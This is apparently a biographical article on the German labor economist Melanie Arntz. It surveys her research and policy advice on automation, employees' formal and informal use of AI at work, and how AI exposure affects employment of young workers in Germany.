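In *Computers as Stepping Stones?* (*Journal of Labor Economics*, 2025), Arntz, Lipowski, Neidhöfer and Zierahn-Weilage examined technological change and equality of opportunity in the labor market. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg used a survey to study fear of automation. They published the work as a discussion paper, *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?*, in 2022 and as an article in *Labour Economics* in 2026.

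### Advice to governments

Arntz was advising ministers before most of these results appeared. In May 2017, the German labor minister, Andrea Nahles, invited her to speak as an expert at the G20 labor ministers' meeting in Bad Neuenahr. In 2022, according to IAB-Forum, she joined the Council of the World of Work, an independent group of experts that writes an annual report for the Federal Ministry of Labor and Social Affairs. When ZEW announced the appointment, Arntz noted that digitalization affects regions to different degrees, a point related to her earliest research. By late 2023 she was also on the ministry's advisory board for monitoring labor shortages.

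In their 2018 chapter, *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, Arnold and colleagues repeated the 2016 warning against treating automatable jobs as lost jobs and cited the Working World 4.0 survey as new evidence that firms adopt technology slowly.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three of the chapter's five authors, set out detailed policies in their report to the research ministry that year. They wanted the government to help technology spread by providing better broadband and suitable data protection law. Industry associations and regional networks could provide information to firms that had fallen behind. Schools, universities and vocational training should teach more of the analytical and interactive skills that the new equipment required, and retraining should help people move out of shrinking occupations. They also called for social policy measures for people who could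 not find work even with this help.

The case for faster adoption is weaker than the rest. In the report's own simulations, adopting 4.0 technology faster than firms had planned led to slightly fewer jobs. New technology had also favored the best-paid workers. Faster adoption might still make firms more competitive in the long run, but the model gave little reason to expect it to help employment within five years.

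Arntz and her coauthors recommended mobility between occupations mainly as a way to reduce inequality. When they doubled how strongly workers in their model responded to better pay and job prospects in other occupations, total employment barely changed. But wages in routine cognitive occupations rose faster, because more people left and those who stayed could bargain for more.

In *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (2019), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage also shifted their emphasis, describing the main challenge as the structure of jobs, not their number. They still called warnings of mass unemployment clearly exaggerated in a 2020 journal article with the same title in German, *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*.

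The 2018 report could not show which kinds of training would help people change occupation, and it called for research on individual workers. Arntz is now studying part of that question in one of her IAB projects, on how people change regions and types of work after losing a job.

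## Research and public statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

On May 12, 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Arntz, then still a professor at Heidelberg, commented publicly on how AI might affect the labor market. Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with statements from researchers, published her comments as "KI und Arbeitsmarkt – welche Effekte sind zu erwarten?" ("AI and the labor market: what effects can we expect?") (Science Media Center Germany, *Prof. Dr. Melanie Arntz*). Her main estimates of how technology had changed employment only went up to 2016 and did not cover generative AI.

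### From ZEW to IAB

Arntz moved to IAB in January 2025 as vice director, succeeding Ulrich Walwei, who had held the post for decades. The job combines management, policy advice and research. According to IAB-Forum, the Federal Employment Agency wanted someone who could represent IAB in high-level policy discussions, while the institute's researchers hoped for an academic who would push new topics forward. Arntz reserves time for research and has built a team to study digital technology and AI. She wants to know who benefits and who comes under pressure, and expects qualifications, work experience and age to matter most.

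Besides her IAB post and her chair at Erlangen-Nuremberg, Arntz co-edits the *Journal for Labour Market Research* and sits on the regional and urban economics committee of the Verein für Socialpolitik, the association of German-speaking economists, according to IAB-Forum (2026).

In September 2026, the German Council of Economic Experts, which writes an annual report on the economy for the federal government, held a hearing with IAB. Arntz and 25 co-authors wrote IAB's statement for the hearing, *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI* (2026), which covers the state of the labor market, the allocation of workers and the effects of AI.

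### Asking employees instead of managers

In Arntz's earlier firm surveys, managers described the equipment they had bought. Such purchases are a poor guide to the use of generative AI, because employees can open a chatbot in a browser without their employer buying anything. Arntz and her colleagues therefore surveyed employees in DiWaBe (short for "digitalization and change in employment" in German). IAB and ZEW run the survey with two federal institutes, BIBB (vocational training) and BAuA (occupational safety and health), and the labor ministry pays for it. In the first round, in 2019, 25% of employees used AI at least rarely, according to BIBB.

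The second round, DiWaBe 2.0, took place between July and December 2024. The researchers started with establishments from a 2021 firm survey and selected 98,049 people who had worked there on June 30 of that year. About one in ten completed an interview, mostly online, which produced 9,410 usable responses. The respondents were 16 to 65 years old and had jobs covered by social insurance. The survey excluded apprentices, student employees and people in marginal jobs.

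The researchers weighted the responses to match the workforce by skill, age and firm size. The weights cannot correct for interest in technology, and people who use AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it. The sample also includes no one who started their first job after June 2021, so it cannot show how AI affects the newest entrants to the labor market.

In *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), Arntz, Baum and colleagues used the survey to study how AI gets into workplaces. The paper first appeared in 2025 as a working paper of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. The team found that 64% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about 20% used it often or always. Their broad definition of AI covered translation programs, voice assistants, diagnostic software and robots that work alongside people, as well as chatbots. Text tools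 were by far the most common, used by more than 80% of AI users.

Only about a third of users said that their employer had introduced their most important AI tool. The researchers called this formal use and all other use informal. Formal users thus made up about one in five employees, which is close to the 10% to 27% of establishments that reported using AI in firm surveys. Although the first figure counts employees and the second counts establishments, the comparison suggests that surveys of managers miss most AI use.

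The distinction between formal and informal use depends only on the tool a person considers most important, so someone who mainly uses a private chatbot account may also work with software the company has installed. Employers may know about informal use and approve of it, or they may be unaware of it.

### Who does not use AI

AI use differed most clearly by education. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) reported in *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* that about a third of employees without a formal qualification used AI, compared with nearly 80% of those with a degree or an advanced vocational qualification. In the later paper, employees with an advanced vocational qualification (master craftspeople and technicians) were about 35 percentage points more likely to use AI than those without a qualification, and graduates were about 25 points more likely, with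 other characteristics held equal. Older employees used AI less. Region and type of establishment made little difference, although public sector employees were less likely to have received new AI tools from their employer.

Arntz and colleagues found no sign that employers were reaching people who would not try AI on their own. Employees whose formal use had increased since 2019 had much the same education as those whose informal use had increased, and did similarly complex work.

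Women were about 6 percentage points less likely than men to report that their use of AI had increased since 2019, a sizable gap given that only 27% of all employees reported an increase. In a March 2026 video for IAB-Forum, Arntz discussed what lower use could mean for women's career opportunities and income. According to the text published with the video, people who use AI often have clear advantages at work.

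The survey only partly supports this concern. Men and women did not differ significantly in how intensively they used AI once the researchers accounted for education and occupation. If part of the gap comes from the jobs that women hold, courses in using AI will not close it. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* also doesn't examine pay or promotion, so the career advantage remains a plausible expectation.

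Employees whose AI use had grown over the previous five years reported more complex writing, programming and mathematics, and more freedom in how they worked, but also greater work intensity. The 2025 report found no significant link between increased use and health. These findings are correlations, and people in demanding jobs may have had more occasions to use AI.

### Does informal use pay off?

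Economists have found in experiments that AI speeds up particular tasks, but *Low Barriers, High Stakes* describes economy-wide productivity gains as limited. Arntz and her coauthors suggested that informal use could help explain this. Employees who experiment on their own can spread AI quickly, but they usually cannot reorganize a department around it.

To compare the two kinds of use, they asked AI users how far they agreed with statements such as "With the help of AI, I work faster or produce more", on a scale from 0 to 4. They then estimated

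*y*ᵢ = *α* + *λ* · Formalᵢ + controls + *ε*ᵢ

Here *y* is the answer of user *i*. Formal equals 1 if the employer introduced that person's main AI tool and 0 if not. The controls include education, personality, occupation, industry and features of the workplace, and *ε* stands for everything else. The term of interest, *λ*, is the average difference in answers between formal and informal users who are alike on the controls.

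Formal users rated the gains in speed, quantity and quality 0.39 to 0.48 points higher than informal users did. The average ratings among all users were about 2 points. Formal users were about 8 percentage points more likely to have taken part in training. AI was used often or always by 45% of formal users and 23% of informal users. About half of formal users worked with specialized diagnostic or analytical software, compared with 30% of informal users.

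AI regularly assigned tasks to only 3.3% of employees, set working hours for 2.5% and evaluated the performance of 0.9%. Formal users of AI were 3 to 7 percentage points more likely than informal users to report such practices.

Workplaces that introduce AI may be better run in general, so Arntz and colleagues also compared people within the same establishment. The differences in training and supervision disappeared, which suggests they reflect company policy, but the difference in perceived productivity remained.

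This check is useful, but it does not rule out the possibility that employers formally introduce AI where it helps most. For example, an insurer might buy AI software for its claims clerks while a colleague in another department uses a free chatbot. The clerks may report larger gains because AI is more useful for their work, even if formal introduction itself adds nothing. The researchers did not interpret their estimates as causal effects. The reported gains are also employees' own assessments of their productivity, and nobody measured their output.

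In November 2026, Arntz, Matthes and Schlenker presented these findings to a wider German audience in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz* and asked in the subtitle whether much use meant little benefit. Employees in information and communication technology used formal AI most often, and informal use was also especially common there. In IAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026), Matthes argued that gains arise where firms build AI into their work, explain it and check the results, and that access alone does not produce them. That claim is stronger than the survey can support. A simpler explanation for the weak aggregate gains is that only about one in five employees used AI often.

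The survey was also two years old by then, and employers had been adopting AI quickly. On the same day, the three researchers published a chart showing, according to its title, that the share of establishments using AI had almost quadrupled since 2024, with large differences by size (IAB, *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"*). Another IAB survey, of about 15,000 establishments a year, shows that the share using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in the second half of 2025, when another 9% planned to use it (IAB 2026).

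Firms took up generative AI much faster than Arntz's 2016 account of slow adoption would suggest, though in late 2025 two-thirds neither used it nor planned to. The 2024 figures predate most of this growth, so it is unclear how much of employees' use is still informal. In spring 2026 Arntz's team was preparing a new firm survey that would trace changes over the previous five years and could be combined with administrative records.

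### Young workers and exposed occupations

In October 2026, Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker compared occupations by their AI exposure in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* ("AI as a job killer for career starters?"). Exposure describes how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by replacing workers or by helping them.

IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) reports no general decline in employment in occupations exposed to AI. Since 2022, full-time employment had grown more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, by almost 6 percentage points among people aged 30 to 39 and by about 5 points among those aged 40 to 64. Among those aged 20 to 29, it fell by 3.8% in highly exposed occupations and by 2.6% in the others, according to *KI und Berufseinstieg*, an article in the trade magazine *manage it*.

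The researchers attributed most of the decline among young workers to Germany's weak economy. Between 2022 and 2025, young people's employment fell by 4.2% in occupations in struggling sectors. The link between the downturn and falling employment was clear and grew stronger over the years. Young workers are especially vulnerable in a downturn, probably because firms can stop hiring more easily than dismiss experienced staff.

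The link with AI was much weaker. Employment in an occupation rises and falls for many reasons, and the estimated effect of AI exposure on young workers was small enough that chance could have produced it. The estimate was therefore not statistically significant, though this does not show that the effect was zero. It became more negative over time, as one would expect if AI were starting to matter as more firms adopted it, but other trends affecting the same occupations could produce the same pattern.

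Young people's employment fell almost as much in occupations highly exposed to AI (3.8%) as in those in struggling sectors (4.2%). An occupation can belong to both groups, so the raw declines do not show whether AI or the economy was responsible. The case for blaming the economy depends on how well the researchers could separate the two influences. AI and a weak economy may also combine to reduce hiring, since a firm under pressure to cut costs has more reason to use AI instead of hiring a trainee.

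People in their thirties did far better in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, while people in their twenties did slightly worse. AI could cause this difference by taking over beginners' tasks and making experienced workers more productive. A hiring freeze could also cause it, because existing employees would stay and grow older while few young people joined them.

The researchers found more reason for concern in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree, where higher AI exposure was associated with falling employment among people in their twenties. Public debate had focused on young graduates, whose occupations are more exposed on average. Co-author Michele Dinelli said the results directed attention elsewhere. These results are early signals. Dividing the data into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely, and German manufacturing was also struggling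 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other researchers in Germany were less reassuring. The news report *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* described an ifo finding that AI was already affecting the labor market and that people starting their careers were suffering.

Part of the difficulty is that exposure combines occupations where AI replaces people with those where it helps them, so a gain in one group can hide a loss in the other. KOF (2026), an economic research institute in Zurich, added a measure based on what people do with AI to its study of the Swiss labor market. The measure draws on work by Handa and colleagues, who matched several million anonymized conversations with the chatbot Claude to work tasks. They also sorted the requests into five categories, including handing over a whole task, working on something with Claude and acquiring knowledge. If AI is replacing young workers, their employment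 should fall most where people hand over whole tasks.

### Arntz's view of AI

When the October study appeared, Arntz said that higher AI exposure "does not necessarily mean" weaker employment, but that AI was developing so quickly that it should be watched beyond 2025 as a possible further influence, according to IAB. She had taken a similar position in 2016, when she warned against equating automatable jobs with lost jobs.

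According to IAB, Arntz said in November 2026 that firms should enable employees to find sensible uses for AI, check its results critically and fit it into existing work. IAB's list of her publications includes her introduction to a 2026 career guide in the newspaper *Die Welt*, under the headline "Fachliche Expertise plus KI wird der Schlüssel zur Karriere" ("Subject expertise plus AI will be the key to a career").

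Arntz takes the same view of her own profession. She told IAB-Forum that she uses AI to refine an argument or test an objection, but warned that "things can go badly wrong" if people use it freely in research before they have learned the craft. Young workers will find this advice hard to follow if AI takes over the simpler tasks that would normally give them that expertise.

In the same interview, she said that "AI will not replace thinking" and that responsibility and judgment remain human tasks. This is a reasonable view of who should answer for a decision, but her studies have not tested it as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

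The publications by Arntz in IAB's list on AI and the labor market include none on AI safety or on regulating AI outside work.
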